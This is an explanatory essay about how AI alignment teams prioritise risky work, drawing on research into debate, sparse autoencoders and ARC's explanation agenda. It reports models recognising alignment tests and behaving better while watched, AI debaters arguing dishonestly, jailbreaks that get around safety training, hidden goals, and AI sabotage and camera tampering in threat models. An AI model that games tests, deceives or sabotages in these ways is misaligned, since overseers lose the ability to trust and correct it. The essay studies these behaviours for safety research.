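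A judge who checks one of the 1,024 steps will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check about 970 of them. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest debater may need one, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that it contains a mistake. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge finds no error in the steps checked and hears one debater insist that there is one.

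Bob can be sure Alice is wrong without knowing where her argument fails. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A computer can quickly prove that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. If Alice argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without learning something about the factors. Experts are often in this position, because they know an answer from experience or by a shortcut, which doesn't help them find the bad step in an argument that uses a different method.

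Some long arguments can still be checked by sampling. If an argument fails only when at least 5% of its steps are wrong, checking 60 steps at random will find an error in a failed argument about 95% of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by arguments that were either this robust or short enough to check in full. They had no solution, and thought the problem might be an important limitation of amplification as well as debate.

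Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate could fail when the best strategy takes too much computing power. The experiments showed that people could exploit this in ordinary language, for every physics question the team had been studying. They didn't establish how common the problem is elsewhere. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts, the answer was "Not systematically", so another physicist might have spotted some of the flaws.

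Even so, the work was well worth the 18 months or so it took a small team. They found a serious problem with the agenda's central assumption, and stated it precisely, well before anyone had AI systems that could debate physics.

### Two repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument at the start. The honest side can then win without unlimited computing power, because it can go through everything its opponent wrote and find the flaw, even in an argument with 1,024 steps.

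The drawback is that somebody has to write the whole argument. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. Debate was originally appealing because the two sides could focus on one disputed detail and leave the rest unwritten.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still zooms in on smaller claims but gives the debaters different jobs. The *prover*, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the *estimator*, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

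This removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument. In the example with the digit of pi, Bob can give each step a 50% chance. Alice doesn't know the digit either, so she can only guess whether his numbers are too high or too low, which gains her nothing on average. Alice now loses if she can't find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas under the original rules Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw in her argument.

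Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game:

- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one who uses obfuscated arguments, with about as much computing power as the prover has.
- An honest prover can always win, provided she can split her claim into smaller ones that she can solve, in a way that is *stable*.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't have a large effect on the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 true steps that are all necessary is unstable. If Bob puts each step at 99.9% instead of 100%, his error on each one is so small that Alice can hardly object. But if the steps were independent, his estimates would imply only a 37% chance that the whole chain is right. Alice needs a different kind of argument, such as a large set of overlapping tests for a piece of software, where doubt about any single test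 hardly matters.

The proof also assumes that the human judge answers the small questions correctly. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists once Alice's strategy is fixed, but training may not find it.

The first version of the proof was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one smaller claim is true given others), and the main theorem didn't hold under that definition. The paper's last three authors found the mistake and corrected it in the July 2026 revision, which uses the probability of each claim taken separately. Anyone who became much more optimistic about debate in 2025 because of the theorem relied on a flawed proof, so it makes sense to be cautious about new proofs, including proofs of impossibility.

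The obfuscated arguments problem turned out to apply to a particular set of debate rules, in which an argument stands unless the opponent can say what is wrong with it. It could easily have been mistaken for a proof that debate was impossible. The new rules only partly solve the problem, because they can't distinguish a true claim with an unstable argument from a false one, so they reject both. This makes debate safer but less useful. If Barnes and Christiano were right that many important questions don't have stable arguments, a system trained this way would often be unable to defend a correct answer. The theorem also doesn't cover amplification, which has its own version of the problem when a task is split into questions that the model can't answer.

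### Four claims that all have to hold

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies the idea to an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument depends on four claims:

1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that the system is mostly honest.
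3. The system won't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The sketch breaks each claim down further and lists *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false. This makes it an unusually explicit conjunctive agenda. It describes its argument as "not strong with current techniques".

Most of the work described so far is about the second claim. The physics debates showed it was false under one set of rules, and the prover-estimator theorem supports it under another, given a reliable judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also mention experiments in which language models played both the debaters and the judge, with some positive results on standard sets of questions. These experiments are useful, but they don't show what happens when the debaters know far more than any person who could check them.

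The other claims have had much less testing. The first could fail if a model avoided trying certain strategies during training and so never learned to play well. The sketch assumes that developers can rule this out. The third relies on continuing to train the system while it is in use. Researchers can't test either claim by using people in place of the AI, because both are about how a model responds to training. The fourth depends on what the system is for, because a few wrong results needn't ruin a research programme, but a single wrong answer about whether to switch off a safeguard could be disastrous.

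The second claim looks more likely to hold than it did in 2020, so one of these three may now be the better place to work next.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify deploying a system they have already built. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most alignment safety cases, because the system it describes doesn't exist yet. Writing the sketch gave its authors new research ideas, and the sketch became the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda.

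### What people can stand in for

A failure with people is informative when its cause would also affect AI systems. The relay players ran out of time reading ten-page documents, but a language model can read ten pages in seconds, so their failure is weak evidence about language models. Barnes, by contrast, had trouble with the two pipes because she knew the answer for one reason and couldn't use that reason to find the mistake in an argument based on a different one. An AI system that has learned physics from millions of examples could easily have the same trouble, perhaps more often than she did.

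A success with people is harder to carry over to AI. If the OpenAI team had reached its 90% target, it would have shown that honest people could beat the best tricks a few dishonest people had thought of. A more capable AI system might think of better ones. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged this, and expected it to be very hard to be confident that any rules would hold up against debaters more skilled than people. People may also be reluctant to lie well, which is why Irving and colleagues recommended assigning the dishonest role at random.

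Both agendas use human judgement in their final form, either directly or to train a model that predicts it, so the experiments' findings about judges apply to the agendas themselves. Ought's judges disagreed widely about single steps in arguments about film reviews, and OpenAI's online workers were often inattentive or poor at critical reasoning. OpenAI responded by screening its judges, which helped with the experiment but doesn't show that even good judges would be reliable enough. The prover-estimator theorem assumes they are, and researchers can test that assumption now, without waiting for better debaters.

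## When is it better to start with an easier part?

It is better to start with an easier part if working on it would make the team more likely to solve the hard part, or if the results would be worth having even if the agenda failed. A simplified version of the hard part often meets the first condition, but a different part that is merely easy may meet neither.

The sorting rule leaves out both benefits because it assumes that a component's chance of success doesn't depend on the team's earlier work and that nothing from a failed agenda is worth keeping. *How To Choose A Subproblem* disputes both assumptions. The ARC researcher who wrote it mentors junior researchers and thinks that they care too little about finding out early whether an approach can work, and that the people who advise them care too much.

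### Failures that a team can repair

The essayist calls dropping a promising approach at the first failed subtask "a quitter attitude", and points out that the Manhattan Project and general relativity both overcame obstacles that looked insurmountable. Both are famous because they succeeded, so they are poor evidence of how often persistence succeeds. The sorting rule can also allow for repairs to an approach.

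It can't account for a team that gets better at repairs by doing easier work first. In the invented agenda from the second section, easiest-first leaves the search method until last and takes about four months longer than the best order. If work on the definition and the application taught the team something about searching, and the only benefit was faster work on the search method, that work would have to drop from 18 months to about 11 before easiest-first took less time.

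A much smaller benefit would be enough if it made the search method more likely to work. The best order takes 21.3 months for a 15.75% chance of success, or about 135 months of work per successful agenda. Easiest-first does slightly better if the search method's chance of success rises from 25% to 30%. Ignoring repair time, the team would only have to fix one in fifteen of the search method's failures to achieve this.

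However, work on the easier part can also inform the harder one. Months spent on a search method may show which definition of deception a search can use, and a team that wrote its definition first might have to rewrite it. The essayist also warns that people overestimate how much a detour will help. Early in a physics career, the essayist was convinced that understanding the Sakai-Sugimoto model, a piece of string theory, would remove all the difficulties in a problem. The model didn't help with that problem or with anything since.

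### What an early failure shows

A team that fails before it has learned the basics may only have shown that it was unprepared. Suppose a component has a 40% chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, a prepared team would solve it 80% of the time and an unprepared team 30%. The chance that the component is feasible would then fall to 12% if the prepared team failed, but only to 32% if the unprepared team did.

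The essay describes three ways to prepare: asking a simpler question, studying a simpler system, or collecting facts. Its running example is the task of extending an ARC algorithm to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The algorithm tracks statistics called cumulants through a neural network. A researcher could first track only averages, choose a simpler network, or measure how the cumulants behave in a real transformer.

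This argument is weaker when the failure is a counterexample, which is just as valid if a beginner finds it. But finding one may take preparation. OpenAI's debate team might have missed the obfuscated arguments problem if it hadn't dealt with simpler tricks first.

The essayist also dislikes recording a task as just a success or failure, because an attempt can show which techniques nearly worked and whether the problem was harder than expected. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a graph can show whether a quantity grows, how fast, and whether it ever jumps. Much of this extra information may be worthless by the standard in the first section, since it won't change any decision. The essayist grants that such work seldom looks useful in advance, but expects that so much information will probably include a surprise that changes the plan.

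The disagreement hardly matters when the work is quick. The essayist would do any 15-minute check that has some chance of being important, while expecting nearly all of them to confirm existing beliefs. If a check has a one-in-640 chance of saving a working month of 160 hours, it saves as much time on average as it takes. Following the sorting rule also means doing these checks, because even a small chance of failure is high per hour when the test takes 15 minutes.

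### Work that keeps its value

When an agenda fails, the skills, facts and software the team gained may still help with the next one. The sorting rule can include this if the team subtracts the work's value to other projects from each component's cost.

In the invented agenda, the application takes nine months. If more than a fifth of that work would be useful elsewhere, the application should come before the search method. The definition should also come before the search method if more than 60% of its six months would be useful elsewhere. (Both figures assume that work on the search method would be useless to anyone else.)

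A fifth is a small share, so a team that prefers the easier work will easily convince itself that a fifth of it is useful. The team should ask whether anyone would have wanted the work if the agenda had never existed.

### Morale and funding

Another argument is that visible progress keeps researchers motivated and funders willing to pay. The evidence for this is thin. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that people often get much more done when they find their work satisfying, but the team is drawing on experience and didn't measure the effect. The team also thinks that a preference for satisfying work draws too many researchers into open-ended science.

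Visible progress can also do harm if a team makes it on easy parts that are useless without the hard part, and then finds it harder to stop. The essayist has seen newcomers waste months or years because they couldn't bear for their first project to fail.

The best evidence on funding so far comes from Lilly's Chorus unit, which had a sizeable budget even though most of its first compounds failed. Lilly had expected most of them to fail, so it counted a quick failure as a result. One drug company doesn't prove much, but the example suggests that a team can sometimes get credit for testing the hard part if it and its funder agree beforehand that a clear negative result is worth paying for.

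### An easier version and an easier part

Teaching the monkey to say one word is an easier version of teaching it to recite Shakespeare. If the monkey can't learn one word, it can't learn a sonnet. Building the pedestal is also easier, but it doesn't test whether the monkey can learn to speak.

A team can tell whether easier work will be informative about the hard part by asking whether failing at it would make them more pessimistic about the hard part. Success is usually less informative than failure, because an approach that works on an easier version of a problem may still fail on the full problem.

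The essayist's rule for toy problems is to find the simplest system that still has the thing you care about. Window glass is mostly silicon and oxygen, with various impurities. To understand how a liquid turns into glass, the essayist studied imaginary materials with only one type of atom, which were much simpler but still turned into glass.

In the transformer example, the essayist expects nearly all the risk to lie in *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between words. Making the algorithm work on a transformer's more routine parts would be progress, but it would be little evidence that the algorithm can handle attention. Researchers would learn more about that by making it work on a single small attention layer.

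### From toy models to Claude

Research on sparse autoencoders includes both kinds of easy work. Researchers hoped to understand a language model by reading its internal activity, which at each layer is a list of numbers, one per neuron. But single neurons are hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in a small language model that Anthropic studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

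A likely cause is *superposition*. A network can store more features (properties of the text, such as being in Arabic script) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. According to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had shown how this can arise in training when each useful feature is absent from most of the data. The earlier paper suggested two main ways to get readable features, training models without superposition or separating the features afterwards, and allowed for a mixture of the two.

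A toy problem helped rule out training models without superposition, which had looked like the cleaner solution. In the problem, a network has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The network reads four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each with a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's next word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average error, on the measure used to train language models, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and its average error is ln 2, or about 0.69.

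The second network predicts better, so training favours a neuron that mixes two kinds of text, even though there is no superposition. Anthropic had also trained real models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, and their neurons were still mixed. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable". The approach was an easier version of the risky part, and its early failure was useful because it sent the team to a different method.

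That method was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the first one's activity. It approximates each list of numbers x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed starting point, each d is the combination of neurons that stands for one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate reconstructions and for using too much feature activity. It therefore learns to describe each piece of text with a few features out of thousands.

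Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, focusing mainly on a set of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training text was Arabic, but Arabic made up 81% of the text that activated the feature and 98% of the text that activated it strongly. Turning the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No single neuron had the same function.

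*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used a one-layer model because it was quick to train and easy to analyse. The paper also noted that one thing that made the model easy to analyse, the nearly direct effect of each feature on the output, might make the results less likely to hold in larger models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published a month earlier, reduced that concern by finding readable features in models with several layers.

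Anthropic wrote in its announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the earlier paper's method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) reported that the researchers had extracted millions of features, including one for sycophantic praise.

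### Better reconstructions

The researchers still had no good way to tell how well the method worked. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single measure of success and found nothing satisfactory, so they relied partly on whether the features made sense to them. Others focused on how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activity with a given number of active features. In April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models and to do more basic science on them.

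Researchers could measure and improve reconstruction, but that was a different problem from finding the concepts a safety check would need. For example, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a design that reconstructs a small model's activity more accurately than the autoencoder it started from, but average accuracy on eight classification tasks rose only from 93.69% with the old features to 93.71% with the new ones. The paper doesn't claim that the new features are easier to understand.

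Google DeepMind's team later wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress this way for much of 2024. The team had started working on sparse autoencoders to find out whether they could make any model's activity readable, but it learned little about this in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

### Harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, published a test on a practical task. They wanted to detect when a user asked a model for help with something harmful, even if the user disguised the request with a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model.

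The rival method was a *linear probe*, one of the simplest classifiers available, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. Smith and colleagues expected the probe to do better on familiar prompts, because its weights come from labelled examples of the task. They thought sparse autoencoders might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relied on a few clear concepts, such as violence or danger, should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

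The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some of the test prompts, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals, only looked harmful.

The linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts. A classifier that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples well. One that used about 20 features fit them well and also did well on unseen prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

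Smith and colleagues also gave linear probes the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activity. This shows whether the reconstruction lost information the task needed. Each score below is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

| What the linear probe reads | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own activity | 1.00 | 0.999 |
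| Original autoencoder's reconstruction | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Reconstruction after training on chat data | 1.00 | 0.96 |

On new prompts, the share of pairs that the probe put in the wrong order rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. The drop in accuracy was too small to see on familiar prompts, so a team that tested only on those would have missed it.

The result doesn't show why the features did worse. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe. Smith and colleagues had not thought of this before the experiment, and it left them much less sure what they had tested.

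The team said this experiment alone wouldn't have made them change direction. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to classify text, remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on some datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority and guessed that the field had invested too much in it.

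*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* observes that relatively few studies had rigorously compared sparse autoencoders with standard methods in the about 18 months since the first encouraging results.

### What the work left behind

The 18 months were still useful, because sparse autoencoders had turned out to be good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

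Sparse autoencoders were useful even in the experiment that counted against them. In an early version, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions and cleaned up the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find similar flaws, so the autoencoder may have saved time without being necessary.

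The skills also lasted. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the model misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activity linked to this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind considers this a job for people with experience of working inside models, although the best direction came from comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

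All this supports the essayist's claim that intermediate work can keep its value. It doesn't show that 18 months was the right amount of time to work on the method before testing it against a simple alternative. Much of what lasted came from using sparse autoencoders to investigate specific questions, and researchers could have done more of that if they had put less effort into reconstruction.

### The case for continuing

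Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the harmful-request experiment tested whether using fewer concepts makes a classifier more reliable, and didn't really test sparse autoencoders. Even if the autoencoders split a model's activity perfectly into concepts that people understand, he would not have expected a classifier based on a few of those concepts to perform much better on new kinds of prompt.

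Marks would rather test them where researchers know about an unwanted pattern but have no data that separates it from the pattern they want. He had worked on one such case, a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when reading people's biographies. His team used readable features to remove the gender information without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought.

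A member of the DeepMind team answered that the team had based its decision on several failures together, and that if sparse autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them. Marks is probably right that the experiment showed little about what a perfect autoencoder could do, but the reply is fair because the team had to decide what to do with the autoencoders it had. Marks himself thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

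Others object to judging the field by such comparisons at all. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post, argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that don't try to understand the model, the research that survives may not be the research that produces understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's post wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

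The newest assessment doesn't clearly support either side. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and found that the usefulness of sparse autoencoders depends heavily on the task and on what researchers compare them with. In one comparison, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. A simple method based on average activity scored 84.5, and the same method applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues still consider the features useful for exploring a model when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

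### Could the test have come earlier?

Nobody could have run the harmful-request test in October 2023 on the model that Anthropic had just decomposed, because a one-layer model is too weak to infer much about what a user intends.

Researchers could have checked their measures of success, though. Anthropic had used a language model to rate how well people could make sense of each feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a later experiment in which scores of this general kind were about the same, in several settings, whether the autoencoder was trained on a normal network or on one with random weights, which hasn't learned anything. That experiment doesn't need a large model. It would have given researchers a reason not to rely on such scores, although it wouldn't have shown that sparse autoencoders were useless.

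By April 2024, 11 months before the negative results, Google DeepMind's team had already made a first comparison between sparse autoencoders and a simple alternative, and it partly favoured sparse autoencoders. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes experiments with *steering vectors*, directions that researchers add to a model's activity to change what it writes. In the older model GPT-2 XL, a single sparse autoencoder feature for anger worked better than an existing steering vector for anger. The results were more mixed for a vector that made the model talk about weddings.

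A single early test would therefore not have been decisive, though several might have been. Suppose a team gives sparse autoencoders a 40% chance of transforming the field. It expects a mature version to beat the simple method on 70% of tasks if they will, and on 20% if they won't. One defeat lowers the 40% to 20%, and three lower it to about 3%. If an immature version would win on only 40% of tasks, instead of 70%, even when autoencoders will transform the field, one defeat lowers the estimate to 33% and three lower it to 22%. These numbers are invented, and defeats on similar tasks would count for less. The example suggests that early tests would have been weaker evidence than later ones but still worth running.

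If DeepMind and others had tried three or four practical tasks in the middle of 2024, they could probably have reached the decision of March 2025 at least six months sooner. Starting with toy models and a one-layer network was still reasonable, because those were easier versions of the risky part, and they ruled out one approach and made another look promising. The mistake was to work next on reducing reconstruction error, which was easy but gave little evidence of whether the features would be useful.

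DeepMind's team now judges its research by tasks linked to specific safety goals, as Neel Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. For open-ended projects it sets a time limit, usually two weeks. The researchers then look for a task that would test whether they have found something real, and they recommend extending the limit no more than once. Lindsey prefers to look for such a task only near the end, and his team once explored a model for a month or two before it found anything definite. DeepMind's team thinks this works for him because he has unusually good judgement and gets to study new models before almost anyone else.

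## How did the Alignment Research Center order the parts of its agenda?

ARC identified the riskiest part of its agenda in 2022, but has made most of its progress on other parts. The risky part is finding explanations for what a trained network has learned. ARC first worked on defining what an explanation is, then concentrated on networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. It had good reasons for both choices, but the case for staying with random networks had weakened by 2026.

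### The plan in 2022

ARC's aim at the time was to solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Paul Christiano described the plan in Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). It had three steps:

1. Define "explanation" precisely enough for a computer to work with.
2. Find explanations for a model's important behaviours.
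3. Check whether a behaviour, on a given occasion, happened because of a given explanation.

Suppose a model often predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. It usually predicts this because it expects a person to stand in front of the camera, but it might do so because it expects someone to hold up a photograph. If all three steps worked, developers could explain the usual case and raise an alarm when the same prediction had a different cause.

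Christiano had some intuition for why defining and checking explanations should be possible, and he expected significant progress within six months. He had no simple argument that explanations could be found efficiently, so he called that step the natural candidate for the main technical risk. Yet he expected it to take closer to 30% of ARC's research effort than 70%. An equal split among the three steps would have given each 33%, so ARC wasn't neglecting the risky step or putting it first.

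### Why the definition came first

Christiano's main reason was that it is much easier to ask whether explanations can be found once "explanation" is defined. Without a definition, researchers can't learn much from a failed search, because there may be no explanation, they may have searched badly, or they may have been looking for the wrong kind of thing.

If a definition let a computer score any proposed explanation, developers could also search for good explanations the way they train models, by making many small changes and keeping those that improve the score. Christiano hoped to run this search while the model was training. If the explanation was no larger than the model, finding it should take about as much work as training the model.

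Christiano knew that an explanation can be larger than the model. In the Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which squares of a grid are on or off at each step. The rules might take 200 bits to write down, while the pattern that explains some regularity in the grid might cover 250 squares. He argued that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it turns up often, so a search that takes no more computing than running the game should find it. He had no clear counterexample to the idea that explanations are about as easy to find as models, and no strong argument for it.

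He also had a way to investigate the risky step before anyone had defined an explanation. He could ask whether a computer, given perfectly labelled examples of real faces and photographs, could learn to use the model's calculations to tell them apart. If it couldn't, nobody could efficiently find and check an explanation that told them apart, because doing so would itself be a way to separate them. The problem would also go deeper than ELK, since in an important sense the model itself wouldn't distinguish the two.

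Christiano made this question his own focus. One of his examples came from number theory. Every prime number passes certain quick tests, but some other numbers, such as 561, often pass one of these tests too. He wanted to know whether there was a mechanical way to turn such a test into one that reliably separates primes from other numbers.

This was a sensible test, because a bad result would have cast serious doubt on the whole plan. Even a good result would have left the risky step unresolved, although Christiano thought a similar argument would then probably show that explanations could be found too.

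ARC would define explanations before looking for them because it needed to know what to look for. Christiano had a separate reason for also working on checking explanations before ARC knew whether it could find any. He based it on what ARC would still have if the search failed.

### What ARC expected to keep

Christiano listed several benefits that would remain if only the other two steps worked. ARC might have methods that found explanations in practice, though not in every case. It would have solved the problems in AI safety that remain once a model's behaviour has been explained. Interpretability researchers would have a precise goal and a way to measure their progress towards it. ARC would also have concrete examples of behaviour that seemed impossible to explain, which would show others where the difficulty lay. He thought complete solutions to alignment made up less than half of ARC's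 expected impact.

Christiano also considered the objection that ARC might have hidden the whole difficulty of alignment inside "finding explanations", in which case solving the other two steps would achieve nothing. Mayer had made the same complaint about a list of parts in which one part was more or less the whole of alignment. Christiano answered that people usually struggle even to define what they want from an aligned AI, so reducing that confusion to a well-defined search would be progress even if the search turned out to be impossible.

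Another ARC researcher expects less of the work to stay useful if the approach fails. In a footnote to *How To Choose A Subproblem*, the researcher writes that ARC's work is so different from everyone else's that most of its intermediate results and tools would lose value. This doesn't flatly contradict Christiano, who called it "a big if" whether the rest of the plan would work. But if the researcher is right, ARC had a stronger reason to test the risky step early than Christiano's account suggests.

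### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He left because he had come to doubt that the agenda could work, and he published his reasons that year with ARC's support. According to Matolcsi, his colleagues usually gave ARC's ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance of success, while his own estimate was about zero. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with the people who studied tiny networks laying bricks in Liverpool and the people who planned what to do with explanations once they had them working in New York.

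His biggest worry was that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American history, and the network has only learned that one word tends to follow the other. ARC would have to accept this as a brute fact, which it called an *empirical regularity*. But a method that accepts brute facts might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as one, and so could miss deception.

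Matolcsi thought it would be very hard to draw the line. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. If the method were rewarded for deeper explanations, it could use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model doesn't know, before it explained anything relevant to deception. He had noticed that ARC kept postponing its hardest questions until it had dealt with empirical regularities, on which it was making no progress, and he came to think the project would probably fail on those regularities.

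His other strong objection was to the step of checking explanations, which ARC called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Suppose an AI has always guarded a diamond by ordinary means. One day thieves attack with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI builds its own swarm to drive them off. The diamond is safe for an unfamiliar reason, but the AI has done nothing wrong. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that ARC's method would ignore this case and still raise the alarm when the AI tampered with the cameras.

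ARC answered that half-finished tampering leaves signs. If an AI fakes the pictures from two cameras and you undo half of what it did, one camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty vault. If you undo half of an honest defence, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi thought this was clever. However, the thief might tamper with the cameras too. An honest AI that protects both cameras would then look as if it had tampered with them, because undoing half of its work would leave one of them open to the thief. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

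An ARC researcher replied to the worry about brute facts by suggesting a more limited goal, which was to develop a formal theory of explanations and apply it convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something. After more discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid brute facts, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The researcher still expected brute facts to be easier to handle once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but said it seemed worth doing some work on both problems at once.

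This applies Christiano's argument for starting with the definition to a new problem. The argument may well be right, but a team that can't tell whether the earlier work is succeeding could use it to postpone the hard part indefinitely.

### The matching sampling principle

Later in 2025, ARC adopted a standard that its methods could clearly pass or fail. They had to compete with random sampling, which means running a model on random inputs and averaging the results. Until then, ARC had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough. Eric Neyman and colleagues explain the new standard in ARC's *Competing with sampling*.

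Estimating the probability of rare events matters for safety because catastrophes may be rare. Suppose developers have a detector that checks whether a model's output would be catastrophic. They could train the model to make catastrophes less likely, but they would need to know how likely catastrophes were. If one happens only once in a trillion runs, they will almost certainly never see it by sampling.

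Neyman and colleagues give an example of how understanding the model could help. The detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in total.

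The estimate in this example holds only if the three conditions are independent. If the model meets all three whenever it decides to cause harm, the true chance is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A useful explanation therefore has to show how the conditions are related.

The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that a method based on understanding can always do at least as well as sampling. More exactly, ARC conjectures that for any type of network there is an estimator that takes the network's weights and an explanation of their structure. The estimator would take no longer than about the time of N sampling runs, and its average squared error would be at most V/N, where V is the variance of the network's output. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights. The estimator also has to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network,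 so that the explanation can't just contain the answer.

An explanation might help with a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 1 for about 49% of inputs, when a simple calculation would suggest 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation is that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

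The estimator also has to be *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it can't assume that untested inputs produce outputs like those of the tested ones. Suppose a network takes 30 bits as input, and a simple calculation suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1. Without an explanation for the 1s, a mechanistic estimator would adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs, out of more than a billion possible ones, and give an average of about 0.00000009.

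A deceptive model can behave well on every input people try, so the estimator should not answer 1 just because the network output 1 on those inputs. If the network really does output 1 on every input, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should answer 1 only once it has that explanation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't fully precise, but it is precise enough to test on one type of network at a time. This was an improvement on ELK. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls finding ELK philosophically sensible but having trouble thinking of experiments to run on current models.

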